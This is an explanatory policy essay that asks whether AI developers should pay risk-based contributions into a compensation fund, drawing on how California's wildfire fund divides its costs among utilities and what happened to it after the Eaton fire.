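# Should AI developers pay into a compensation fund according to their risk? The lesson of California's wildfire fund

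## Why an AI compensation fund is being discussed, and the ways to charge for one

A compensation fund is a pool of money that the firms in an industry pay into so that people harmed by any one of them can collect. California has had one for wildfires since 2019. The state's three big private power utilities contribute to it, and it pays claims when their equipment starts a fire. Some scholars now propose a similar fund for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

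People are discussing a compensation fund because they worry that an AI system could do more damage than its developer can pay for. A shared fund would let victims draw on more than one company's money. Somebody has to decide how much each company contributes, and that decision affects safety as well as fairness, because a bill gives a company a reason to take more care only if doing so lowers the bill.

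### Liability and the harm it leaves unpaid

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. For example, if a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a court holds the developer responsible, the developer pays the patient. Usually the victim has to prove carelessness, which lawyers call negligence. For some unusually dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant, the victim only has to prove that the activity caused the harm. Both rules compensate victims and give companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

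Both functions weaken when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it owes. For example, a developer with $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage pays $10 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims or taxpayers bear the other $90 billion.

The loss of deterrence can be calculated. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an accident, *L* the damage and *A* the developer's assets. The expected harm to society is *p* × *L*, but the developer's expected bill is *p* times the smaller of *L* and *A*. If the accident just described has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year and the developer's expected bill is $100 million. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year to society but $50 million to the developer. If the safeguard costs $200 million a year, a developer that considers only its own bill will not buy it.

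For a developer as rich as Anthropic, the judgment-proof problem seems to arise only with the very largest accidents, though a smaller developer would face it much sooner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, puts the company's money on hand at about $131 billion. This money is not a reserve for victims, since the company has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites three past disasters whose costs can be compared with that sum. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, the CrowdStrike software outage of 2024 cost some tens of billions, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic could pay for an accident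 as costly as NotPetya many times over, but the pandemic's cost to the United States was about 120 times what the company has.

Insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer collects premiums and pays claims that the insured company could not pay alone. But insurance brings two problems. The first is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the cost. A driver with full theft cover, for example, may stop locking the car. The second is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover. If every developer can have the same policy at the same price, the one with the most dangerous models signs first and the safest stays out, so the price has to rise. Insurers try to limit both problems by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more, and leaving the first part of any loss, called the retention, with the company that caused it.

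A compulsory fund largely avoids adverse selection, because the safest members cannot leave, but it remains exposed to moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that helps to insure AI risks, argues that insurers can still make an industry safer if its incentives were already poor. A judgment-proof developer fits that description, because it was ignoring much of the damage it could cause before anyone insured it. Whether cover makes it more or less careful depends on what the insurer or the fund requires in return.

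### The insurance market in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered most AI losses because nothing in the policies excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how it ended. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising out of generative AI. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation.

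Insurers need permission from state regulators to use such clauses. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The news site The Information reported in April that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

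Insurers that have permission to exclude AI risks do not necessarily use it. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, has said it has no current plans to use its clause. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), an executive who helped write the standard forms said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought the extent would stay unclear at least until policies come up for renewal.

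These filings mostly concern businesses that use AI. The companies that build it are more relevant to the case for a fund, and the evidence about them is thinner but points to a large shortfall in insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic settled a single copyright dispute for $1.5 billion, five times that amount. CSIS writes that Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement from its own balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, says that insurance "didn't fully pay for" it, so an insurer may have paid part of it. On either account, most or all of the money seems to have been Anthropic's own.

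Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list risks generously in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but this warning is consistent with what insurers are doing.

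Little cover is available, perhaps because generative AI is hard to insure. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested it in 2025 against nine long-standing criteria of insurability, and CSIS reports that it failed three. CSIS lists two of these as the size of the worst possible loss and the insurer's ignorance of what the customer is doing with AI. It is inconsistent about the third, giving it as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another. The average is hard to estimate. Losses from false content that AI systems presented as fact have been as small as the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's advice.

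The worst possible loss is the harder obstacle. Insurance works by spreading many largely unrelated losses, so that in any year most customers pay in and a few draw out. AI does not fit this pattern well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in the same week.

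A developer can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into doing so. Unless the captive buys reinsurance from outside, it only moves the parent's money into a separate account. A shared fund would add the other members' money, but it would do little to even out losses, because it would have only a handful of members and their models may well share the same flaws. Trout concedes that pooling does little for rare catastrophes, but sees the benefit as giving somebody with money at stake a reason to study the risk and insist on safeguards.

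### Which harms a fund might cover

AI harms range from injury to one person to the deaths of very many people, and a fund need not cover them all. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) begins with a small-scale case, in which ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal, and ends with AI-enabled military systems that start or escalate a war.

The case for a fund is weakest for everyday injuries. The victim is known and a court can value the harm in money, and Tran observes that private insurers have historically coped best with this kind of risk. A developer with billions in cash can also pay such claims itself. The case would be stronger if insurers widely adopted their new exclusions, because someone hurt by a small company's AI product might then find nobody able to pay.

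If an AI agent disabled a payment network or a regional power grid, thousands of businesses would lose money at once, much of it from lost trade. The drafters of a fund would have to decide whether to pay for lost trade or only for injuries and physical damage, and the size of the fund would depend heavily on that decision.

Most people who call for special arrangements have mass casualties in mind, for instance from a biological weapon that someone built with a model's help. Trout and colleagues think that covering such disasters, as well as infrastructure collapse and loss of control over an AI system, will need purpose-built institutions, possibly including a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own. Even these institutions could not cover the worst case, because, as Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, nobody would be left to sue if AI wiped out humanity. A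 fund is most useful for losses that are too big for one developer and its insurers but that the members could cover together, or jointly with a government.

As of late 2026, a fund of this kind appears to exist only as a proposal. In July, Trout and colleagues described a developers' mutual that had yet to be built, and in September CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes. Tran compares existing schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents but does not propose a specific institution for AI.

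### Five ways to divide the bill

Suppose a fund needs $900 million this year from three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has revenue of $60 billion, Birch $30 billion and Cedar $10 billion. Of all hazardous use (say, AI agents that work unsupervised in hospitals and power grids), 30% runs on Alder's models, 50% on Birch's and 20% on Cedar's. Birch has better safeguards, so the expected loss from each hour of such use is half what it is for the other two. Over the past five years, Alder's products accounted for 50% of claims by value, Birch's for 10% and Cedar's for 40%.

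| Way to charge | Each member pays according to | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | nothing; the sum is the same for all | $300m | $300m | $300m |
| Size-based | revenue, at one rate for all | $540m | $270m | $90m |
| Exposure-based | share of hazardous use | $270m | $450m | $180m |
| Risk-based | expected loss, after safeguards | $360m | $300m | $240m |
| Experience-rated | own past losses | $450m | $90m | $360m |

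An equal contribution is the easiest to calculate but the hardest on small members. Cedar pays 3% of its revenue and Alder 0.5%. A size-based contribution removes that imbalance by charging every member 0.9% of revenue. A fund could measure size by computing power instead of revenue.

Neither method rewards a company for taking precautions, but a size-based charge still restrains the amount of risky activity to some extent, because a company that operates on a larger scale pays more. Trout makes the same point about insurance premiums set by a customer's size, scale of deployment and economic sector.

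An exposure-based contribution is tied more closely to the danger. Birch now pays the most, because its models do the most hazardous work. It can lower its bill by withdrawing them from hospitals and power grids, but not by making them safer there.

Under a risk-based contribution, it can do both. The fund multiplies each member's exposure by the loss it expects from each unit of exposure. In the example, that gives 30 for Alder, 25 for Birch (half of 50) and 20 for Cedar, and the fund divides the $900 million in those proportions. Birch's safeguards save it $150 million a year compared with the exposure-based charge. Since the total is fixed, Alder and Cedar make up the difference. The method depends on someone's estimate of expected loss, which Birch's rivals have an incentive to dispute.

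Experience rating uses a developer's past record instead of an estimate of its risk. It suits everyday injuries, which are common enough for a bad record to be evidence of risk. For catastrophes, the record provides almost no evidence, because a developer with no disaster in five years may be careful or just lucky. Experience-rated and risk-based charges can also differ widely. Cedar pays $360 million based on its record but $240 million based on its expected losses, and its record may reflect a product it no longer sells.

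A fund can combine these methods. Trout's version of a mutual, for example, would charge by risk profile and level of activity together.

### What "uniform" can mean

People often call the alternative to risk-based charging a "uniform" contribution, but they disagree about what that means. It can mean the same sum for everyone, such as $300 million from each of the three developers. It can mean the same rate per unit of size, so that Alder pays six times as much as Cedar. It can also mean that one formula with no term for conduct applies to everyone, even though the resulting bills follow exposure to danger quite closely.

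The shares that California set for its wildfire fund in 2019 reflected how much each utility was exposed to fire-prone land, but they do not change with a utility's later behaviour or the fires it later causes. The fund is therefore not a precedent for charging every AI developer the same amount, or for ignoring danger when setting charges.

From here on, "equal" means that every developer pays the same sum, and "size-based" means that every developer pays the same rate. "Uniform" on its own means only that the formula doesn't depend on a developer's conduct, so equal, size-based and exposure-based contributions are all uniform.

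## How California's wildfire fund divides its costs among utilities

California created its wildfire fund in July 2019, about six months after its largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), filed for bankruptcy. PG&E faced claims from fires that had devastated several Northern California communities in 2017 and 2018. The state's other two big private utilities, Southern California Edison (Edison) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), suffered sharp credit downgrades. According to the California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California’s Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), the downgrades could have caused defaults on billions of dollars of debt and bankrupted both companies too. The Authority is a public body that insures homes against earthquakes, and the state chose it to also manage the wildfire fund.

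### Liability without fault

A California utility can owe damages for a fire even if it did nothing wrong. The state constitution requires compensation when the government takes or damages private property for public use, and owners can claim it without proving negligence. Courts extended this doctrine, called inverse condemnation, to private utilities because power lines serve the public and because, the courts reasoned, a utility can spread the cost of damage among its customers. California is the only state to have done so, according to the California Earthquake Authority. If a well-maintained power line breaks in a storm and burns down a house, the utility has to pay for the house. It generally has to pay for injuries and other harm only if it was negligent.

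The courts' reasoning has a gap, because a utility cannot raise its prices without permission from its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and the CPUC lets it pass on wildfire damages only if it ran its system prudently. In 2017 the CPUC found that SDG&E had not done so before the Witch Fire of 2007, and SDG&E's shareholders had to bear the cost. PG&E warns investors in a securities filing that the CPUC could refuse it too, even after a court has held it liable under inverse condemnation. A utility could therefore owe victims for all the damage without being able to pass any of the cost on to its customers.

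In April 2019 a team convened by Governor Gavin Newsom set out three remedies. The state could lend utilities money to pay claims quickly, make them liable only when at fault, or create a fund that paid claims outright. On July 12 Newsom signed the resulting law, Assembly Bill 1054 (AB 1054), which created a fund that pays claims outright, with the lending scheme as a fallback. Edison and SDG&E, the two big utilities that were not bankrupt, had until July 27 to commit to contributing, and both did. If either had refused, the state would have had only the lending scheme, under which a utility repays everything it draws.

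LegalFina's *Section § 3291*, an online copy of the relevant statutes, sets out further conditions that PG&E had to meet before it could join. It had to resolve its bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, provide for the victims of its earlier fires, and obtain the CPUC's approval of its reorganisation in light of its safety history. For fires that started before it left bankruptcy, the fund would pay at most 40% of each claim. The legislators knew about PG&E's record, since the findings in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) mention a major utility that was on criminal probation and had committed a series of safety violations. They responded with conditions on entry but did not add a surcharge for past fires or violations to PG&E's contribution.

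### Half from shareholders and half from customers

The fund's target was at least $21 billion, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from their customers. The shareholders' half is $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year from 2019 to 2028. The utilities may not raise prices to recover these payments, so the money comes out of profits. AB 1054 also required the three companies to make their first $5 billion of safety investments without the profit that customers would normally pay on them, which is a further cost to shareholders.

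Customers pay through a charge on their electricity bills until the end of 2035. It replaced an older charge that repaid the state for electricity it had bought during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. The older charge was due to end around 2021, so the new one kept bills from falling but did not raise them.

The customer charge is the same for all three utilities. The California Department of Water Resources' *60-day Notice Regarding 2026 Wildfire Nonbypassable Charge* (2025) explains how the department calculates it. The department has to collect $902.4 million a year, the average yield of the older charge from 2013 to 2018. It forecasts the total electricity the three utilities' customers will use, leaving out exempt customers such as those on low incomes. It then calculates the rate needed to raise the required sum, allowing for late payments, unpaid bills and any surplus or shortfall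 from earlier years. For 2026 it forecast 155.8 million megawatt-hours and calculated a rate of $5.91 per megawatt-hour, or about $3 a month for a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours. The rate has varied between $5.30 and $6.52 since 2020.

This half of the fund is therefore based on size. A household in central San Francisco and one on a forested hillside contribute the same amount for each unit of electricity they use, and a utility's customers pay no more if its lines run through areas prone to wildfire.

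Customers pay more into the fund than shareholders do. Their payments of $902.4 million a year total about $13.5 billion over fifteen years, compared with $10.5 billion from shareholders. But shareholders paid most of their money at the start, so it could begin earning interest sooner than the customers' money, which arrives gradually. Under AB 1054, the fund's administrator must also spend the utilities' contributions before the customers' where practicable.

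### The allocation metric

The shareholders' half needed a rule for dividing it among three companies with very different territories. The statute calls this rule the allocation metric, and Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 3280* reproduces it. It depends on the CPUC's map of high fire-threat districts, which are areas of "elevated" or "extreme" fire risk. Let *A* be the number of square miles of a utility's territory inside those districts and *L* the number of miles of its power lines there. The utility's starting share is

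½ × (*A* ÷ total *A* for all large utilities + *L* ÷ total *L* for all large utilities).

For example, a utility with 50% of the dangerous land and 70% of the power lines on it would start with a share of 60%.

The state then reduced the share of any utility that had already invested in fire prevention and raised the others' shares in proportion to their starting shares. Suppose three utilities start at 60%, 30% and 10%, and the smallest receives a reduction of four percentage points. The other two divide those four points in a ratio of 60 to 30, so the final shares are about 62.7%, 31.3% and 6%. These figures are invented because the statute gives neither the real starting shares nor a rule for the size of a reduction.

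California's Director of Finance had until July 17, 2019, five days after the governor signed the law, to set the utilities' shares. The Legislature had already written the percentages it expected into the statute, so the director had little left to decide. Those percentages produce the following contributions.

| Utility | Share | Initial contribution | Ten annual contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
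| PG&E | 64.2% | $4,815m | $1,926m | $6,741m |
| Edison | 31.5% | $2,362.5m | $945m | $3,307.5m |
| SDG&E | 4.3% | $322.5m | $129m | $451.5m |
| All three | 100% | $7,500m | $3,000m | $10,500m |

These contributions are based on exposure. An equal split would have cost each company $3.5 billion, nearly eight times what SDG&E owes and about half of what PG&E owes. The California Earthquake Authority says the metric also reflects the number of customers, but the formula for the three large utilities does not include customer numbers.

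AB 1054 did base contributions on customer numbers for small utilities, those with fewer than 250,000 accounts. It offered them membership for $625 per account at the start and $25 per account each year. For any one fire, they could have drawn at most three times what they had paid in, but none of them joined.

The metric is a rough measure of exposure because it counts a square mile of "elevated" risk the same as a square mile of "extreme" risk, and a mile of line beside a dense suburb the same as a mile in remote forest. It therefore indicates where a power line could start a dangerous fire better than how much the fire would cost.

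The fund's cost-sharing formula rewards care only through its adjustment for past prevention, which counts only what a utility had done by 2019. The state set the shares in July 2019 and would revise them only if another large utility joined. PG&E therefore pays 64.2% of the annual contributions through 2028 whether it buries its most dangerous lines or neglects them.

### The new shares of 2025

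The Eaton fire of January 2025, which an Edison power line may have started, threatened to use up much of the fund. In response, the Legislature passed Senate Bill 254 (SB 254), which Newsom signed on September 19, 2025. It provides for a separate account of up to $18 billion for fires that start on or after that date. Customers and shareholders would again each contribute half. The customers' $9 billion would come from extending their charge for another ten years, from 2036 to 2045.

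For the shareholders' half, the utilities would pay $300 million a year from 2029 to 2045, a total of $5.1 billion. They would pay another $3.9 billion in five yearly instalments if the administrator found that the account was likely to run out. The administrator must first decide, by the end of 2028, that the money is needed, and the CPUC must approve the customer charge before the utilities owe their annual payments.

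SB 254 sets the shares at 47.85% for PG&E, 47.85% for Edison and 4.30% for SDG&E, rather than using the allocation metric. If the utilities have to pay both parts in full, their payments compare with the 2019 shares as follows.

| Utility | Annual payments, 2029–2045 | Further payments, if needed | Total | Total under the 2019 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | $2.44bn | $1.87bn | $4.31bn | $5.78bn |
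| Edison | $2.44bn | $1.87bn | $4.31bn | $2.84bn |
| SDG&E | $0.22bn | $0.17bn | $0.39bn | $0.39bn |

The new shares move about $1.47 billion of the potential cost from PG&E to Edison. There is no known official explanation for the change. The statute contains none, and the California State Assembly's *Senate Third Reading SB 254* (2025), a staff analysis prepared for legislators before the vote, lists the percentages without comment. PG&E's *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery FAQs* (2025), a presentation for investors, calls the shares "rebalanced" without explaining why.

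PG&E's and Edison's old shares add up to 95.7%, and half of that is 47.85%, so the Legislature seems to have left SDG&E's share alone and divided the rest equally between the two bigger companies. Perhaps legislators thought Edison should pay more after the Eaton fire, which would be a crude form of experience rating. They may also have thought that two very large utilities should pay the same. Either way, the new shares no longer follow the 2019 measure of exposure. If the fire-prone land and lines are still distributed roughly as they were in 2019, Edison now pays about one and a half times its share of the exposure, and PG&E pays about three-quarters of its share.

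Bargaining may also have influenced the shares, because each utility had a veto. According to LegalFina's *Section § 3299*, each company had 15 days to accept or decline, and a single refusal or failure to answer would have voided the scheme for all three. All three accepted. Edison had good reasons to agree despite its larger share. It faced enormous claims from the Eaton fire, and SB 254 allows a utility in that position to seek permission to issue bonds to finance claims that the original fund cannot pay. PG&E had less need of a rescue in 2025 and got a smaller share. This is a guess about motives, but requiring unanimous consent does favour shares that every member can accept over shares that closely match risk.

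Legislators nearly changed the system again in 2026. A deal on wildfire liability would have paid survivors faster and denied bonuses to utility chief executives in years when their companies ignite fatal fires. It collapsed hours before the Assembly was due to approve it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). SB 254's terms therefore still apply.

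### Where a utility's conduct counts

Carelessness does not change a utility's contributions, but it can cost the company money after a fire. In principle, the utility itself pays the first $1 billion in damages from all the fires it starts in a year. The fund pays only for damages above this retention, which is higher if the utility has to carry more than $1 billion of insurance.

In practice, PG&E's customers pay nearly all of the retention. Since 2023 they have funded a self-insurance scheme that covers the first $1 billion of claims each year. PG&E itself pays 5% of those claims, up to $50 million a year, and the scheme pays without the CPUC first reviewing whether the company acted reasonably. A retention encourages care only if it falls on the people who decide how much care to take, and PG&E's shareholders bear only about a twentieth of this one.

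Under SB 254, a utility's retention could depend partly on its conduct. The administrator periodically recommends how much insurance each utility should carry, based on its safety record, its fire prevention and the risk in its territory. A utility with a poor record might have to carry more than $1 billion of insurance, which would raise its retention. But if customers pay for the insurance, the higher retention would do little to discipline shareholders.

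The next safeguard is the safety certificate, issued by the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety. To get one, a utility must be carrying out an approved wildfire prevention plan, have a safety committee on its board, and tie executive pay to safety. The certificate helps the utility after a fire, when the CPUC decides in its prudence review who bears the cost, but it doesn't lower the utility's contributions.

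A utility applies for this review once it has settled substantially all the claims from a fire, although the administrator can order it to apply earlier. The CPUC then has 12 months to propose a decision and can take another six. It decides whether the utility acted, in relation to the ignition, as a reasonable utility would have in good faith with the information available at the time. The utility has to prove that it did, unless it has a certificate. In that case it is presumed to have acted reasonably until somebody, such as a consumer group, raises "serious doubt" about its conduct, after which it has to prove its case like any other utility.

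If the CPUC finds that the utility acted reasonably, the utility owes the fund nothing and the fund bears the loss. Otherwise, the utility has six months to repay the costs that the CPUC disallows. The CPUC can also allow part of the costs because of factors beyond the utility's control, such as extreme winds that made a fire worse.

The first review under these rules concerns two PG&E fires, the Kincade fire of 2019 and the Dixie fire of 2021. State investigators traced the Kincade fire to a broken cable on a transmission line and the Dixie fire to a fir tree that fell on a smaller line. PG&E does not dispute either cause, but argues that the cable failed underneath a metal clamp, that a drone inspection less than six months earlier had found no damage, and that the tree had looked healthy to its patrols. By the end of September 2025, the fund had paid about $674 million towards the two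 fires. PG&E also asked to charge customers for $1.59 billion of claims and related costs that neither the fund nor insurers had covered, plus about $314 million for repairing its own equipment.

On November 13, 2026, the CPUC published a proposed decision that would authorise PG&E to recover costs from both the Kincade and Dixie fires (CPUC, *New Filings*, 2026). The commissioners still have to vote on it. If they adopt it, PG&E will probably have to repay the fund little or nothing. The proposal came seven years after the Kincade fire and five years after the Dixie fire, so any penalty for carelessness can arrive long after the managers responsible have left.

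A utility that loses its review may not have to repay everything. AB 1054 caps repayment at 20% of the utility's transmission and distribution equity, which is roughly the money shareholders have invested in its power lines and related equipment. PG&E's cap is about $4.7 billion, based on 2025 figures. Repayments for other fires that started within three years of the one under review count towards the same cap. The cap does not apply if the administrator determines that the utility showed "conscious or willful disregard" for the rights and safety of others, or if the utility had no valid safety certificate on the day the fire started. The second exception gives utilities a strong reason to keep their certificates, since their shareholders could otherwise have to repay the full amount.

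SB 254 weakened the penalty for later fires. A utility that has to repay the new account may subtract the contributions it has already made to that account, provided it has not subtracted them before. If *D* is the amount that the CPUC disallows, *E* the equity, *P* the repayments for other fires within three years and *C* the contributions available to subtract, the utility owes

the smaller of *D* and (20% × *E* − *P*), minus *C*.

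Suppose PG&E's equipment starts a fire in 2035 that causes $12 billion of damage, and its cap is still $4.7 billion. The self-insurance scheme covers the first $1 billion and the account pays the other $11 billion. If the CPUC finds that PG&E acted reasonably, PG&E repays nothing. If the CPUC disallows the whole $11 billion, the cap limits PG&E's share to $4.7 billion. The seven annual contributions it will have made by then, worth about $1 billion, count toward that cap, so PG&E owes about $3.7 billion and the account loses about $7.3 billion. If PG&E had also paid its full $1.87 billion of further contributions, it would owe only about $1.8 billion.

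Because of the cap, PG&E would owe the same $3.7 billion after a $20 billion fire as after a $6 billion one. The law therefore recreates part of the judgment-proof problem. The deduction also oddly favors careless utilities, which can use their contributions to reduce their penalties, while careful utilities never get theirs back.

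## What happened to the wildfire fund between 2019 and 2026

California set up the wildfire fund to keep its three big private utilities solvent while they made their equipment less likely to start fires. Its designers aimed for a 75% chance that the money would last ten years and did not intend the fund to be permanent. For about five years it helped reassure the utilities' lenders, but then a single fire threatened to use up most or all of the money.

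### What the fund achieved

The clearest success was PG&E's recovery. The company left bankruptcy less than a year after the state created the fund, and the California Earthquake Authority says the fund allowed PG&E to raise the money it needed. The Authority runs the fund, so it is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible. Few investors would lend to a company that could owe billions for its next fire unless they knew who would pay. Edison and SDG&E also avoided the bankruptcies that seemed possible in 2019.

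Credit ratings recovered more slowly. For more than five years, PG&E's rating stayed below investment grade, the level that many cautious investors require. Fitch was the first of the big agencies to restore it to investment grade, in September 2025. In the same month, S&P lowered Edison to BBB-, the bottom of investment grade, largely because legislators were adding less money to the fund than S&P had expected. The fund seems to have reassured lenders only as long as they thought it held enough money.

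The fund's effect on safety is harder to determine, because AB 1054, the law that created it, also set up the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, gave utilities a faster way to recover safety costs, and tied executive pay to safety. The California Earthquake Authority writes that the law stimulated tens of billions of dollars of investment in reducing risk. From 2019 to 2024 the CPUC allowed the three utilities to collect about $27 billion from customers for wildfire-related costs, on top of the charge for the fund. California introduced the duty to file a wildfire prevention plan in 2018, before the fund existed, and other western states have since copied it.

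The fund probably helped indirectly, by making borrowing easier for utilities that had to pay for safety work up front and by rewarding them for holding a safety certificate. The fixed contributions gave utilities no reason to spend more on safety.

Even a clear fall in the number of fires started by power lines would not show how much the fund had helped. The number also varies with wind and rain, and all three big utilities joined the fund just as regulation became stricter. Smaller utilities in fire-prone areas are a possible comparison, because they also have to file prevention plans but never joined the fund. However, they are so small that one or two fires could hide any difference. Large fires continued. PG&E's Dixie fire came two years after the fund began, and Edison's equipment probably started the Eaton fire.

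### The Eaton fire

In January 2025, winds of more than 100 miles per hour crossed parts of Southern California where almost no rain had fallen for nine months. More than 14 fires broke out. Two of them, the Palisades fire and the Eaton fire, spread from house to house through whole neighbourhoods and together killed at least 31 people. Investigators attributed the Palisades fire to arson, and it has not led to claims on the fund. The Eaton fire, which destroyed much of Altadena, may have started at a transmission line that Edison owned but no longer used.

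Edison opened a compensation scheme for survivors in late 2025 and began to settle claims, which made the fire eligible for the fund. In July 2026 Pedro Pizarro, the chief executive of Edison's parent company, told investors that "no other viable alternatives have appeared" to explain the fire, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire* (2026). A court still refused insurers' request to hold Edison liable without a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Judge Balks at Holding Utility Liable for LA Wildfire* (2026). By the autumn, Edison and its parent faced around 2,000 lawsuits from 38,000 plaintiffs, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’*.

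The fire's total cost is not yet known, but early estimates put insured losses above $15 billion and total losses well above that. The California Earthquake Authority warned in April 2026 that the fire "may well deplete" the fund. The fund's largest single expense is subrogation claims, which home insurers make to recover from the utility what they have paid homeowners.

If claims came to $18 billion, Edison's own insurance would cover the first $1 billion and the fund would pay the other $17 billion. After that and the payments for PG&E's earlier fires, about $3 billion of the original $21 billion would remain, ignoring investment income and the timing of contributions. Edison's shareholders contribute $3.3 billion to the fund, but they would owe that even if the fire had never happened. PG&E's shareholders contribute about twice as much, and most of their money would go to victims of Edison's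 fire. Edison would normally have to repay the fund at most $4.3 billion, and only if the CPUC found that it had acted unreasonably.

If claims emptied the fund, the cap on repayments would disappear, according to Claims Journal's *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (2026). The other members, PG&E and SDG&E, could then lose some of their protection as well as their money because of a fire that neither of them started. They and their customers would also have to help pay for the new account under SB 254.

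With only three members, the fund could not spread such a loss widely, and dividing the same total contributions differently among them would not have left more money in it. A different formula could have helped only by making the fire less likely. Because the state fixed the shares in 2019, Edison could not have lowered its contributions by taking down an unused line. Even if the state had updated the shares every year, removing one line would have saved Edison very little. To reward that precaution properly, the state would have had to estimate how dangerous each line was.

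An estimate of risk in 2019 might not have singled out Edison either. PG&E had the worse record at the time, so a risk-based formula might have charged PG&E even more and Edison even less. Charging by risk can improve incentives over many years, but the member that pays the most may not be the one that causes the next disaster.

### What a more durable fund would cost

SB 254 ordered the fund's administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, to study what could replace or strengthen the fund. In its April 2026 study, the Authority estimates that a fund would need $36 billion to have a 75% chance of staying solvent for 20 years. This is twice the $18 billion SB 254 provides for.

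The estimate comes from a simulation. The insurance broker Aon combined several commercial wildfire models, which generate possible fires and estimate the damage each would do to property that existed in 2025. Some of these models also identify which fires utilities caused. For the others, Aon used how close a fire started to power lines and how much damage it did to estimate the probability that a utility caused it. The modellers then converted the damage into likely settlements, including compensation for distress and legal fees, and generated thousands of possible 20-year sequences of losses.

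In simplified form, if *C*ₜ is the fund's capital at the end of year *t* and *L*ₜ is what it pays in claims that year, then

*C*ₜ = 1.05 × *C*ₜ₋₁ − *L*ₜ,

where 1.05 reflects an assumed 5% return on investments. The capital required is the smallest starting amount that keeps *C*ₜ above zero for all 20 years in 75% of the sequences. With $36 billion, the fund typically keeps its capital throughout, and in some lucky sequences it grows to about $80 billion. But it has a 10% chance of running out within 11 years and a 5% chance of running out within seven.

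The designers of the original fund accepted a one-in-four chance that it would fail within ten years. If the Eaton fire empties the fund, their estimate could still have been right, since events with those odds happen often. It would not be surprising if their models had underestimated large fires, but one failure is too little evidence to tell whether they did.

The new estimate has similar weaknesses. The companies that built the wildfire models had "very sparse data" on actual losses to check them against, and converting damage into settlements relied heavily on expert judgment. The California Earthquake Authority regards its figures as points within a range, more useful for comparing designs than for predicting costs. It compares three versions of the fund as follows, assuming that customers pay the whole cost. The monthly charges would be added to the existing charge of about $2.50.

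| Design | Starting capital | New monthly charge for an average customer |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fund | $36bn | $8.50 |
| Larger fund with limits on damages | $29bn | about $7 |
| Smaller fund with reinsurance | $11bn, plus at least $3.5bn a year in premiums | $12.25 |

The limits on damages would include a ban on punitive damages and a maximum of $150,000 per claim for distress and similar harms. The fund would also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers and funds, to cover annual losses between the level expected once in ten years and the level expected once in a hundred. The fund could then start with much less money, but customers would pay more, because reinsurers charge a multiple of the average loss to cover rare disasters. The administrator had also concluded that reinsurance would cost customers more under the original fund, and bought none. Reinsurance might have preserved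 much of the fund after the Eaton fire, but that does not make the decision a mistake, since the administrator would have had to pay premiums every year without knowing when such a fire would come.

A few bad years could still empty a $36 billion fund, and California has no automatic rule for refilling it. The Authority thinks investors may therefore keep charging the utilities extra for the risk. If customers had to refill the fund, they would pay another $8.50 a month. One remedy is a retrospective assessment, a contribution that members owe only after a loss. SB 254's conditional payments partly work this way, but the Authority calls the new account a stop-gap.

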